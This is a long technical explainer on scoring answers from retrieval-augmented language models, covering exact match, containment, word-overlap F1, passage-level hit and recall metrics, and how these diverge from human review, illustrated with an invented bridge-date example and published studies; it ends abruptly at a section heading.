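# Automatic scoring and manual evidence review of answers from retrieval-augmented language models

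## What a score can say about an answer and its retrieved evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection for passages related to a question and gives some of them to a language model along with the question. The model can then use those passages in its answer. Without them, it can draw only on what it learned in training, which stops at some date and leaves out anything missing from the training data, such as yesterday's news or a client's files.

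Developers usually evaluate these systems on a test set, a list of questions that each come with a reference answer, which is the answer or list of accepted answers treated as correct. An automatic rule compares the model's answer with the reference answer and records a pass or a fail. Running the rule on ten thousand answers costs almost nothing, and it produces the same result every time. But a pass shows only that the two texts agree in the way the rule requires. It doesn't show whether the search found anything useful, whether the passages support the answer, or whether they affected what the model wrote. Anyone who wants to repair the system or rely on it needs to know those things.

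### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the builders split each document into passages, often called chunks, and load them into an index for fast searching. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, describe a common arrangement in which an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index stores the vector with the text. Chunk size limits what the system can answer. A very small chunk may lack the sentence that a question depends on, and a very large one includes irrelevant text along with the useful part.

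When a question arrives, a typical system goes through these steps:

1. The system may rewrite the question as a search query. In a conversation, "explain this concept further" has to become a query that names the concept.
2. A retriever scores the passages in the index against the query. Sparse retrieval, with the BM25 formula as the usual example, looks for shared words. Dense retrieval compares vectors, so it can find a passage that makes the same point in other words. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.
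3. The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* is a number the builders chose.
4. A reranker, often a language model itself, examines this shorter list more closely and reorders it.
5. An assembly program keeps the passages that fit a fixed allowance of text, sometimes shortens them, and joins them to the question.
6. The model generates the answer. Some systems also produce citations, markers that tie a sentence of the answer to a particular passage.

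The reference pipeline for the 2025 RAG track at TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates how much the retrieved material is narrowed. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that two retrievers each fetched 1,000 passages per query, and the software merged and reranked them and passed on the top 100. Participating systems used lists like these to write answers of at most 400 words with sentence-level citations.

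A high rank in such a list means that a passage resembles the query, but the passage may not answer it. In their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write, "Retrieval returns candidates, not answers." The same holds for newer agentic systems, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. These systems may run steps 1 to 4 many times, but the stages are the same.

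Citations need similar caution because they may not show where the answer came from. The model generates them much as it generates the rest of its text, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that some systems add them in a separate pass after generating the answer.

### Passages returned and passages that reach the model

*Evidence* means the retrieved passages that reached the model's input, as distinct from everything the search returned. Barnett and colleagues distinguish three ways the system can fail between the search and the answer. The passage with the answer may rank too low for the search to return it. The search may return the passage, but the step that assembles the model's input may leave it out. Or the passage may reach the input, but the model may fail to extract the answer from it. The user sees much the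 same poor answer in all three cases.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DetouR*, a paper on agents that search in several rounds, put the relation between returned passages and evidence into an equation. For a given question, let *G* be the set of passages that the test set marks as necessary, *D* everything the searches returned, and *W* the passages that went into the model's input. Then, over a whole set of questions,

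Pr[*G* ⊆ *W*] = Pr[*G* ⊆ *D*] × Pr[*G* ⊆ *W* | *G* ⊆ *D*].

The left side is the share of questions for which the model received every necessary passage. The factor Pr[*G* ⊆ *D*], called coverage, is the share for which the search found every necessary passage. The other factor, retention, is the share of those covered questions for which all the necessary passages reached the model. The equation is exact because *W* is a subset of *D*.

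Suppose the search finds the necessary passages for 90 questions out of 100, and the assembly step keeps them for 60 of those 90. Coverage is 0.90 and retention is about 0.67, so the model receives the necessary passages for only 60 of the 100 questions. A retrieval score of 90% would be accurate for the search, but it would mislead readers who took it as a measure of what the model received.

Such losses can come from the way search results are merged, as well as from a tight limit on text. Some merging rules, such as reciprocal rank fusion, favor passages that appear in several result lists, so a passage that only one search found tends to be dropped, even if it is the one with the answer.

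### Four properties of one answer

In an invented example, a test set contains the question "In what year did the Tarn Street Bridge open?", with the reference answer 1931. The example uses two passages from the document collection. One, from a town history, reads, "The Tarn Street Bridge opened to traffic in 1931." The other, from a record of the river, reads, "The flood of 1931 left Tarn Street under a metre of water." An answer to the question can have or lack each of four properties.

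**The answer is correct** if the bridge opened in the year the answer gives. The reference answer is the test set's record of when the bridge opened, and it can be incomplete or out of date. An answer match, the automatic rule that compares the model's answer with the reference answer, is therefore only indirect evidence that the answer is correct.

**The search retrieved the right passage** if at least one of its results correctly answers the question. In this example, the town history does. The flood record contains the number 1931 but does not answer the question. A passage match is an automatic rule that checks whether retrieved passages contain the reference answer or carry the identifier of a listed source. If the rule checks only for the number, it may accept the flood record.

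**The evidence supports the answer** if the evidence, read by itself, states or implies the answer to the question asked. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s", where *P* is a source and *s* is a statement. The test needs a complete statement, so a reviewer first expands the bare "1931" into "The Tarn Street Bridge opened in 1931." A listener would agree that this is true according to the town history, but not according to the flood record. A passage that dated the start of construction to 1928 and put the opening three years later would also support the answer, because it implies 1931 without stating it.

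**The model used the evidence** if different evidence would have changed the answer. Use is a causal claim, whereas support is a relation between two texts. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw much the same distinction between corroborative sources, which support an output, and contributive sources, which influenced it. Their contributive sources are mostly training documents, but the distinction also applies to passages in the input. Reading the answer next to the evidence cannot show whether the model used that evidence. A test for use has to change the evidence because, as *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues, two systems can behave identically on the original evidence and differently once it changes.

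### How the properties come apart

The table lists six possible outcomes for the invented question. We can fill in the second column only because we invented the example, and nobody testing a real system would have that information.

| Evidence in the input | Where the answer came from | Answer | Correct | Right passage retrieved | Supported | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town history | The town history | 1931 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
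| Town history | Training | 1931 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Flood record only | Training | 1931 | yes | no | no | no |
| Flood record only | The only year in the input | 1931 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Flood record; the assembly step dropped the town history | Training | 1931 | yes | yes | no | no |
| A guidebook with a misprint | The guidebook | 1913 | no | no | yes | yes |

If the input includes the town history and the model answers 1931, a reviewer can confirm in a few seconds that the answer is correct and supported. That is enough for many purposes, but the check doesn't show whether the model took the year from the passage or learned it in training and would have given the same answer without the passage.

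Now suppose that the search misses the town history and retrieves only the flood record. The model still answers 1931, because its training data happened to include the date of the bridge. An answer match passes the answer because it is correct, and a passage match passes the retrieval because the flood record contains the number 1931, even though the record contains nothing about the opening of a bridge. A citation might not expose the problem. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that already has the answer to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document on Berlin's night life because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. The model could cite the flood record for 1931 in the same way.

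In a stranger version of the flood case, the model has no stored date for the bridge, so it gives the one year it finds in its input. The evidence caused the answer, but the answer is right only by coincidence. Wallat and colleagues would not call a citation of the flood record faithful, because their definition requires the document to support the statement as well as influence it. For scoring, it seems more useful to record support and influence separately, because ignoring evidence and misreading it both make a model unreliable but need different fixes.

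An answer can also be supported by its evidence and still be wrong. Suppose that the guidebook swaps two digits and gives the bridge's opening year as 1913, and that no other passage on the bridge reaches the model. The model answers 1913. The answer passes the test for support, as it should, because the guidebook does give that year and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. The model has done what it is meant to do in a RAG system, but the answer is wrong. Retrieval may even have caused the error. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *RAG-Stress* that misleading evidence can lead a model to replace an answer that it previously gave correctly. Preventing such errors requires a better collection or a search that prefers better sources.

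If the model receives both the guidebook and the town history, there is no single verdict on whether the evidence supports its answer, because each passage gives a different year. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) treats conflicting evidence as a separate condition, in which the system should flag the conflict rather than simply pick a side.

The properties partly constrain one another. If the evidence supports the answer and the evidence is true, the answer is correct. If the model received the right passage, nothing else in the input contradicts that passage, and the answer is correct, then the evidence supports the answer. But correctness, which most automatic scores are meant to measure, does not by itself imply any of the other three properties.

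### What a misread score costs

Suppose the model receives the town history and writes "It opened in the autumn of 1931," but the scoring rule accepts only the bare year. The rule marks this correct answer as a fail. Enough fails of this kind will make a sound system look faulty, and its builders may spend weeks on a new retriever when they should have changed the scoring rule.

A lucky pass causes harm later, when the model's training no longer supplies the right answer. In the flood case, the score does not show that the search failed, and it will not as long as the test questions concern facts the model met in training. The same system may then be used on a client's private files, where training is no help. Or the town historian may find that the bridge opened a year later than everyone thought and correct the document, while the model keeps answering 1931.

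A score can correctly show that a system failed and still lead readers to look for the fault in the wrong part of the pipeline. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider systems that first select an object, such as a page or a record, and then fetch passages about it. The system may select a poor object, the selected object may never reach the model's input, or the model may not use the evidence it receives. These failures need different fixes, and a single retrieval score does not distinguish between them.

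*post-graph-rag* (2026) gives an example from the retrieval engine of the same name. The assembly program added passages until one exceeded the remaining length allowance, then stopped. When the first passage was too long, the program added none, and the model replied that it had no information even though the search had found the answer. The defect didn't affect any retrieval metric, because those metrics counted what the search had found. The developers tested and discarded three explanations, all involving earlier stages, before they found the defect. They now recommend logging how many characters of retrieved text reach the model.

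## Rules that compare the answer with a reference answer

Comparing an answer with a reference answer ignores the retrieved passages, so it measures only one of the four properties, whether the answer is correct. For short factual questions, most such comparisons use exact match, containment or word-overlap F1. These rules differ in how much extra or missing wording they allow, and all three usually normalize both texts first.

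### How the rules work

Normalization removes differences between the answer and the reference answer that rarely affect the meaning. In the standard version, which Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, the scoring program converts both texts to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles, so "The autumn of 1931." becomes "autumn of 1931". Some programs delete more, such as the one that Zhou and colleagues use, which also removes prefixes that introduce an answer.

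In what follows, *a* is the model's answer, *r* is a reference answer, and n(*x*) is the normalized form of a text *x*.

An answer *a* passes exact match if n(*a*) = n(*r*) for at least one accepted answer *r*. A system's score is the share of its answers that pass.

Containment passes *a* if n(*r*) occurs anywhere in n(*a*) for at least one *r*. This suits models that answer in sentences. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applied exact match to a system whose answers averaged about five tokens (words or pieces of words) and containment to chat models whose answers averaged 30 to 50. A very short reference answer can match by accident, as "7" does in "1907". To limit this, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) accepted a contained string in its main search runs only if it had more than three characters.

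Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and counts the words that the two texts share. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the normalized answer has *A* words, the reference answer has *B*, and they share *m*, then

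F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*A* + *B*).

When the list has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. A system's score is the average over all questions.

If the earlier question about the Tarn Street Bridge has the single reference answer 1931, the answer "It opened in the autumn of 1931" fails exact match and passes containment. After normalization it has six words, one of which is 1931, so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. The table gives the scores for that answer and five others.

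| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931. | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| It opened in the autumn of 1931. | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Nineteen thirty-one | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1931 or 1932 | no firm answer | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The bridge did not open in 1931. | no | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1913 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Exact match produces no false passes here, but it fails two correct answers. Containment passes one of them, but it also passes the hedge and the denial. F1 scores the hedge higher than the correct sentence, and it scores the correct sentence and the denial the same because both have six words and share one with the reference answer.

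Partial credit makes more sense when the reference answer is longer. "Leonardo" gets an F1 of 0.50 against "Leonardo da Vinci", which seems fair for an incomplete name. But "15 May 1931" gets 0.67 against "14 May 1931", even though the date is wrong.

### Good answers that fail

Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a test set built from real Google searches, and collected answers from 12 systems, which gave 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair without knowing which system had produced the answer or whether it was on the reference list. They could search the web for evidence. A third person settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed. Of the 1,490 pairs, 493 were correct by human judgment but failed exact match.

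Of the 493 answers, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer but were worded differently. Some used another form of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Others added or dropped a minor word, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens", or put the right answer inside an explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Each of these three kinds made up about a tenth of the total. Normalization can also create a mismatch. For example, deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which doesn't match "s block".

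In another 20.6% of cases, the question allowed more answers than the list contained. One question asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the list did not include the US Postal Service, which is a good example. In a further 15.0%, the answer and the reference differed in detail, such as "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date when the American flag gained its fiftieth star. Most of the rest came from faults in the test set, either an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. For the largest ethnic group in Mexico, the list had "K'iche" where it should have had "Mestizos", an error that loosening the rule cannot fix.

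Units cause a similar problem with numbers. In a small test by Pagadala and colleagues, the scorer marked 12 of 36 answers from Nemotron, an open-weight model, as wrong even though the input contained the decisive passage. An AI review of the 12 found that six gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students" or "65 albums", where the list of reference answers had only the number. Accepting them would raise the score from 24 to 30 out of 36. The review was unblinded and done after the scores were known, so the count of six deserves some caution.

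One remedy is to write each reference answer as a regular expression, a pattern that accepts several forms of the same text. A pattern for a date can accept both "14 May 1931" and "May 14, 1931". Kamalloo and colleagues tried this with 444 older questions whose reference answers are patterns. Human judgment gave scores that were on average 9.9 points higher than the patterns did, compared with 24 points higher than exact match on NQ-Open. The two experiments used different questions and only some of the same systems, so the comparison is rough. Patterns also can't accept an answer that their writers didn't think of.

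### Bad answers that pass

Exact match rarely passes a bad answer unless the reference answer is wrong or out of date. Containment is more likely to pass one because it ignores everything around the matching words. An answer can pass even if it hedges ("probably 1931, though some sources give 1932"), names several candidates without choosing one, or mentions the reference answer only to reject it.

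An answer can also mention the right name while talking about something else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response to "Who wrote *The Great Gatsby*?" stating that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends, but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. A containment rule marks this response correct because it includes Fitzgerald's name, even though the response doesn't identify who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

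One study compared the rules with human verdicts on answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. False passes were much rarer than false fails, at 1.1% of all answers compared with 14.7%. These figures imply that the rules had a sensitivity of about 80% (the share of good answers that they passed) and a specificity of about 96% (the share of bad answers that they failed).

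The causes of the errors varied with the style of the answers. The researchers sorted 100 errors for each system by cause. For the retrieval system with very short answers, 48 were cases where the answer gave only part of the reference answer, while 60 of those for ChatGPT-4 were paraphrases. A change to the scoring rule that corrects many errors for one system may therefore correct few for another, and it can change the gap between their scores even though the answers are the same.

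The human verdicts in this study also followed the reference list more closely than those of Kamalloo and colleagues. The annotators removed questions whose reference answers had severe errors of form, but they kept reference answers with factual errors and judged against them. One question was where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live. The reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma", and the annotators marked "the East Side of town" as incorrect, although it is arguably fair. The 1.1% and 14.7% therefore measure how well the rules detect agreement in meaning with the reference answer, and only partly how well they detect correct answers.

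### How human judgment changed the rankings in 2023

A rule that marked the same share of good answers wrong for every system would understate all the scores but usually preserve the ranking. The two 2023 studies show when this does not hold.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems, ten of which retrieved passages. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered without passages. One received 64 sample questions with their answers, and the other received only the question. The table shows six of the systems, with scores in percent on the same 301 questions.

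| System | Exact match | Human judgment | Rank by exact match | Rank by human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 1 | 2 (tied) |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 67.1 | 3 | 8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 10 | 12 |
| InstructGPT with samples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 11 | 1 |
| InstructGPT without samples | 12.6 | 71.4 | 12 | 4 (tied) |

The most telling comparison is between the two InstructGPT rows, which differ by 21.3 points under exact match but only 4.4 under human judgment. The samples seem to have taught the model mainly to answer in the short form that the reference list uses, and exact match counted that change in form as a gain in knowledge.

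Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they order every pair of systems the same way, and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance. Across the 12 systems, τ between exact match and human judgment was 0.23, and F1 did only a little better at 0.37. Without the two InstructGPT versions, τ for exact match rises to about 0.66, recomputed from the published scores. Exact match therefore ranked systems with similar answer styles fairly well, and most of its disagreement with human judgment came from comparing them with InstructGPT, which wrote differently. InstructGPT's first place under human judgment is less certain than its rise from eleventh, because it led EMDR² by only about eight questions.

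In these human scores, review could change an automatic fail to a pass but not a pass to a fail, because the researchers added the accepted answers to the reference list and then scored the systems again. Any answer that had already matched still passed. This probably matters little for exact match, which produces few false passes, but the same procedure would inflate scores based on containment.

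Wang and colleagues found a smaller change in ranking. On Natural Questions, the retrieval system scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5 under the automatic rule (59.2% to 57.9%) but lower when people judged the answers (68.9% to 73.0%). The other three systems kept their places. On 1,938 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, all five systems kept their order, although each scored roughly eight points higher under human judgment.

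The reversal involves two different rules, since the retrieval system was scored by exact match and ChatGPT-3.5 by containment. The retrieval system gained less from human review even though exact match is the stricter rule, probably because its developers had trained it on this kind of question and answer, so its wording already resembled the reference answers. The paper also has a second set of human scores that ranks the systems differently, but only the scores given here fit the precision and recall that it reports for the rules.

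### Formatting errors that look like findings

Newer tests often have the model put its answer on a separate line, which keeps the explanation out of the comparison. A program called a parser finds that line and extracts the answer, but it can fail because of small differences in format. In the search experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, the parser looked for a line that began with "Exact answer:". Nemotron put that line in bold type 23 times, and the parser rejected it each time because it began with asterisks. In the runs that supplied the decisive passage, deleting the asterisks raised the number of answers scored as correct from 21 to 25 out of 52.

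A second parsing error was far larger. Pagadala and colleagues study whether a model repeats a wrong answer that has already appeared in the conversation, which they call a hint. In a trial run with made-up material and a small model, the parser accepted 154 of 400 answers without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong hint. The parsing error made this look like strong evidence that a wrong hint destroys accuracy.

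The researchers read the responses and found the correct answer in every one that had failed. The prompt had told the model to cite its source, and the model had written "[S1]" after the answer, which the parser kept as part of the answer. In the bridge example, the program would compare "1931 s1" with "1931" and record a fail. After the researchers deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, all 800 answers were scored correct.

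Human review in 2023 mostly raised scores that were too low. Here, the error created an apparent effect where there was none, because the model added the marker to 246 answers without the hint and to all 400 with it. A larger sample would have made the false result look more certain. Any comparison of prompts carries this risk, because changing the prompt can easily change the answer's format.

Pagadala and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the responses that the scorer fails. This would have caught the marker, but finding hedges that the scorer passed requires reading a sample of passes as well.

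### One rule checked against human labels

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou and colleagues edited passages to support a planted wrong answer. Their rule sorted each output by whether it matched the reference answer, only the planted answer, or neither. They then sampled 150 outputs from each group, so the sample included both passes and fails. People labeled which answer the model had committed to, and could also label an output as hedged or as some other answer. The table's rows show the human label, and its middle columns show the rule's label.

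| Human label | Rule: reference answer | Rule: planted answer only | Rule: neither | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 146 | 2 | 9 | 157 |
| Planted answer | 0 | 143 | 6 | 149 |
| Hedged | 3 | 4 | 71 | 78 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Agreement | 97.3% | 95.3% | 90.0% | 94.2% |

The rule has no separate label for hedging, so a human label of "hedged" or "other" counts as agreement with "neither". That leaves 26 errors. Aliases and formatting caused 12 of them (46.2%), hedged answers 7 (26.9%), answers that named several entities 5 (19.2%), and added explanation 2 (7.7%).

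Of the 26 errors, 15 affect whether an answer is scored as correct. Eleven of these are false fails, in which the model gave the reference answer and the rule missed it. The other four are false passes, three of them hedges. In the remaining 11 errors, the rule confused the planted answer with a hedge or some other answer, which affects only the study's main measure, the rate at which models adopt the planted answer.

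The rule did much better here than exact match did in 2023. The prompts asked for short answers and the researchers capped their length, which probably explains much of the improvement.

The 94.2% accuracy applies only to the sample, which has equal numbers of outputs from three groups that are not equally common in the full experiment. Suppose that 85% of all outputs matched the reference answer, 10% matched only the planted answer and 5% matched neither. With the error rates in the table, the rule would be wrong on about 3.2% of outputs, compared with 5.8% in the sample. A condition with more outputs in the "neither" group would have a higher error rate. A later section explains how to correct a full set of automatic scores using a reviewed sample.

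### A reviewed sample too small to rank two systems

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) compares systems on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. Its automatic rule accepts an exact match with the reference answer or an equal number after normalization. For the four systems that retrieve evidence, this rule accepted between 10.3% and 11.7% of answers, while a review accepted between 23.3% and 30.0%. Lunyakin treats the automatic scores as lower bounds.

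The automatic scores cover 145 questions, while the reviewed scores cover a sample of 30 for each system. Calculating a proper ratio would require the automatic score on the same 30 questions, which the main results do not list. If those 30 were easier than average, part of the increase came from the choice of questions. The reviewer was also a language model, Llama 3, and nobody had compared its verdicts with those of people.

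The direction of the gap is still plausible, since exact match had the same weakness in the 2023 studies. For KDAF, Lunyakin's own system, which finds evidence through a graph of companies, filings and pages, the automatic score was 11.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9% to 17.2%. The reviewed score was 30.0%, with an interval from 16.7% to 47.9%, so the two intervals barely overlap. For a system that used BM25, the two intervals overlap widely, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no increase to a very large one.

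The order of these two systems also reversed. BM25 scored higher under the automatic rule, 11.7% to 11.0%, but KDAF scored higher after review, 30.0% to 23.3%. The automatic results differed on only one of the 145 questions. In the review, KDAF answered nine of 30 questions correctly and BM25 answered seven. With so few questions, each reviewed score has a confidence interval about 30 points wide, and BM25's runs from 11.8% to 40.9%.

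Both systems answered the same 30 questions, so comparing them question by question is more precise. KDAF did better on three, BM25 did better on one, and they tied on 26. KDAF's estimated lead is 6.7 points, with an interval from a 6.7-point lead for BM25 to a 20.0-point lead for KDAF. Lunyakin therefore does not conclude that either system is better.

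## Rules that check whether the right passage was retrieved

Models can answer correctly even when retrieval is inadequate, as *TRIAGE* (2026) found for a system that searches a graph of facts. Developers therefore score retrieval separately with a passage match, which checks either strings or identifiers. A string match accepts a passage that contains a reference answer, usually after the same normalization used for answer matches. An identifier match accepts a passage whose identifier is on a list of sources marked in advance as relevant. Researchers call these sources gold passages, pages or documents.

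### One ranked list under each rule

A search returns a ranked list, and the rule considers only the first *k* results.

- **Hit at *k*** is 1 if at least one of the first *k* passages passes, and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the share of questions with a hit.
- **The top-1 rule** is hit at 1, so only the first passage counts.
- **Recall at *k*** is the share of the passages that should be found that are among the first *k*. If *G* is the gold list and *D*ₖ the first *k* results, recall at *k* is |*G* ∩ *D*ₖ| / |*G*|, averaged over questions.

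Papers use different names for the string form of hit at *k*. Mao, He and colleagues (2020) call it "top-k retrieval accuracy" in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021) call it "top-20 recall" in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They report 82.1% for Natural Questions, meaning that at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer string for that share of the questions.

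Suppose the collection in the bridge example has 1,000 passages, 40 of which contain "1931". The gold list for the question consists of the town history and an engineer's report. The search returns these five passages, which do not include the engineer's report.

| Rank | Passage | Contains "1931" | On the gold list | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The flood of 1931 left Tarn Street under a metre of water." | yes | no | no |
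| 2 | "Work on the Tarn Street Bridge began in 1928, and it opened three years later." | no | no | yes |
| 3 | "The Tarn Street Bridge opened to traffic in 1931." (town history) | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | "The mayor opened the Tarn Street Bridge in May 1931." | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | "Buses cross the Tarn Street Bridge every ten minutes." | no | no | no |

The rules score this list as follows.

| Rule | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
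|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, string form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hit, identifier form | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall, string form | 1/40 | 1/40 | 2/40 | 3/40 |
| Recall, identifier form | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does any passage support the answer? | no | yes | yes | yes |

Under the string form, the top-1 rule passes because the flood record matches the string, even though that record answers a different question. The identifier form correctly fails the flood record, but it also fails the first two results together, even though the second implies the right year. String recall is nearly useless here because its denominator includes every passage that mentions 1931 for any reason.

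### Matching passages that do not support the answer

Asai and colleagues checked how often a passage contains the reference answer without supporting it. They sampled 20 training questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer string, and read the passages. For 30% of the questions, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer.

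One question was who plays Skyler in the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. All three passages name Paris Berelc, the right answer, as a cast member, but none connects Berelc with the role. Another question was who developed the first periodic table with eight columns. The reference answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The matching passage mentions Mendeleev's work in passing, then describes how John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups, so a model that relied on it would probably answer Newlands.

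The 30% is six of 20 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The check shows that the problem is common but gives little idea of how common. It also covered only questions that had passed the string rule, so the share of all questions would be lower.

In the same paper, Asai and colleagues ran a somewhat larger check, on 50 questions, of a classifier they had trained to decide whether a passage supports a known answer. They read up to two accepted and two rejected passages per question. The classifier was correct on 95% of the passages it accepted and 96% of those it rejected, although the rejected ones contained the answer string. A program can therefore separate many spurious matches from real support. The check does not show how common spurious matches are, because the sample took similar numbers of passages from each group.

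*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a much lower rate. One of the researchers read 200 sets of gold passages, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, a test set whose questions need facts from more than one passage. Every set contained the answer string. The researcher judged 176 sets (88%) sufficient and 16 (8%) borderline, because the answer was present but easy to miss. The other eight (4%, with an interval from 1.5% to 7.0%) did not support the answer, because the passages either contradicted the reference answer or contained a form of it in the wrong relation. A lower rate is to be expected, since these passages had passed both forms of the rule, whereas those that Asai and colleagues read had come straight from a search.

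Matching on short numbers produces many false matches, because a figure such as "41%" can occur many times in a report with unrelated meanings. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. One of their tests matched the numbers and quoted phrases of each required fact against candidate passages and images. Compared with human review, the matching had a precision of 0.21, so about four in five matches did not establish the fact.

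The first two rates (30% and 4%) are calculated over questions or sets of passages, and the third (79%) over single pairs of a passage and a fact, so they measure different things. Together they suggest that the error rate depends mostly on how distinctive the answer string is and how the passages were chosen, so a rate from one test set should not be applied to another.

Identifier matching avoids most of these accidents, but a hit can still leave the model without enough to answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of assistants that search their past conversations. The question is how many days a camera accessory took to arrive. One record gives the order date, February 5, and another gives the arrival date, February 10. A search that finds only the order record scores a hit, because one listed record is enough, but the model can't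 calculate the delivery time from that record alone. Recall would be 1/2, showing that a record is missing. For questions that need more than one record, the useful figure is the share with a recall of exactly 1, which is coverage in the earlier equation.

### Supporting passages that the rules miss

The cutoff can cause the opposite error, which is to fail a search that found good support. JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about deferring exams, always passes six passages to its model. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports its hit at 1 as 0.667 and its hit at 3 as 0.889 over 36 questions, so the first supporting passage was at rank 2 or 3 for eight questions. The top-1 rule counts all eight as failures, although the model received the supporting passage each time. Hit at 1 is a fair measure of ranking, but it understates how often such a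 system gives its model a supporting passage.

The string form also misses passages that imply the answer or word it differently. This happens often when the answer requires counting, subtraction or reading a chart. Yuan and colleagues examined 208 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a test set of long PDF files. For 46% of them, the answer string did not appear on any page that supplied the evidence. Any string match on those questions would therefore come from an unrelated page.

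A gold list may also be incomplete. One of Yuan and colleagues' example questions asks for the largest recorded percentage of voters who thought a campaign had more mudslinging than earlier ones. The gold list includes the chart on page 7, which gives 92%. Page 34 repeats the figure in another chart and in a sentence, but a search that returns page 34 instead counts as a miss.

To measure how common this is, Yuan and colleagues looked for copies of each required fact, counting a copy only if it gave the same value for the same entity. In their main sample, 19.5% of 154 questions had a copy outside the gold list. The true share may be higher, because a language model did the labeling and missed some copies. When two people reviewed 15 of the questions it had marked as free of copies, both found copies for two. Correcting for such misses would raise the share to about 30%, but that estimate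 relies on only those 15 questions. Among questions about financial reports, which state the same figure in several places, 14 of 26 had copies.

The effect on scores is large for the 46 questions with a copy on another page. The table gives the percentage of these questions for which the top-ranked page was right.

| Retriever | Gold page | Answer string | Any page that states the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
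| BM25 (text) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| E5-base (text) | 19.6 | 30.4 | 39.1 |
| ColPali (page images) | 37.0 | 39.1 | 54.3 |
| ColQwen2 (page images) | 43.5 | 39.1 | 56.5 |

The gold list understated the performance of all four retrievers, but by different amounts. ColQwen2 leads BM25 by 23.9 points when only the gold page counts and by 13.0 points when any page that states the fact counts, so nearly half of its apparent advantage on these questions came from finding the particular page the annotators had chosen. Over all 208 questions, copies missing from the gold list lowered each retriever's score by only 3 to 5 points. Plain errors in the list, such as printed page numbers entered as positions in the PDF, lowered scores by 5 to 10 points.

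Comparisons between retrieval systems are least reliable when the list of relevant passages has only one entry. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) tested this with a Wikipedia test set built to list every relevant passage. When the list was cut to one passage, the outcome depended heavily on which passage was kept, unless one system was far better than the others. Matching passages by identifier can also reject a correct result. In the knowledge base behind *Lost at the End* (2026), some passages appear under two identifiers with exactly the same characters, so a retrieved copy would be marked wrong if only the other copy's identifier were listed.

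### Two gold lists in BrowseComp-Plus

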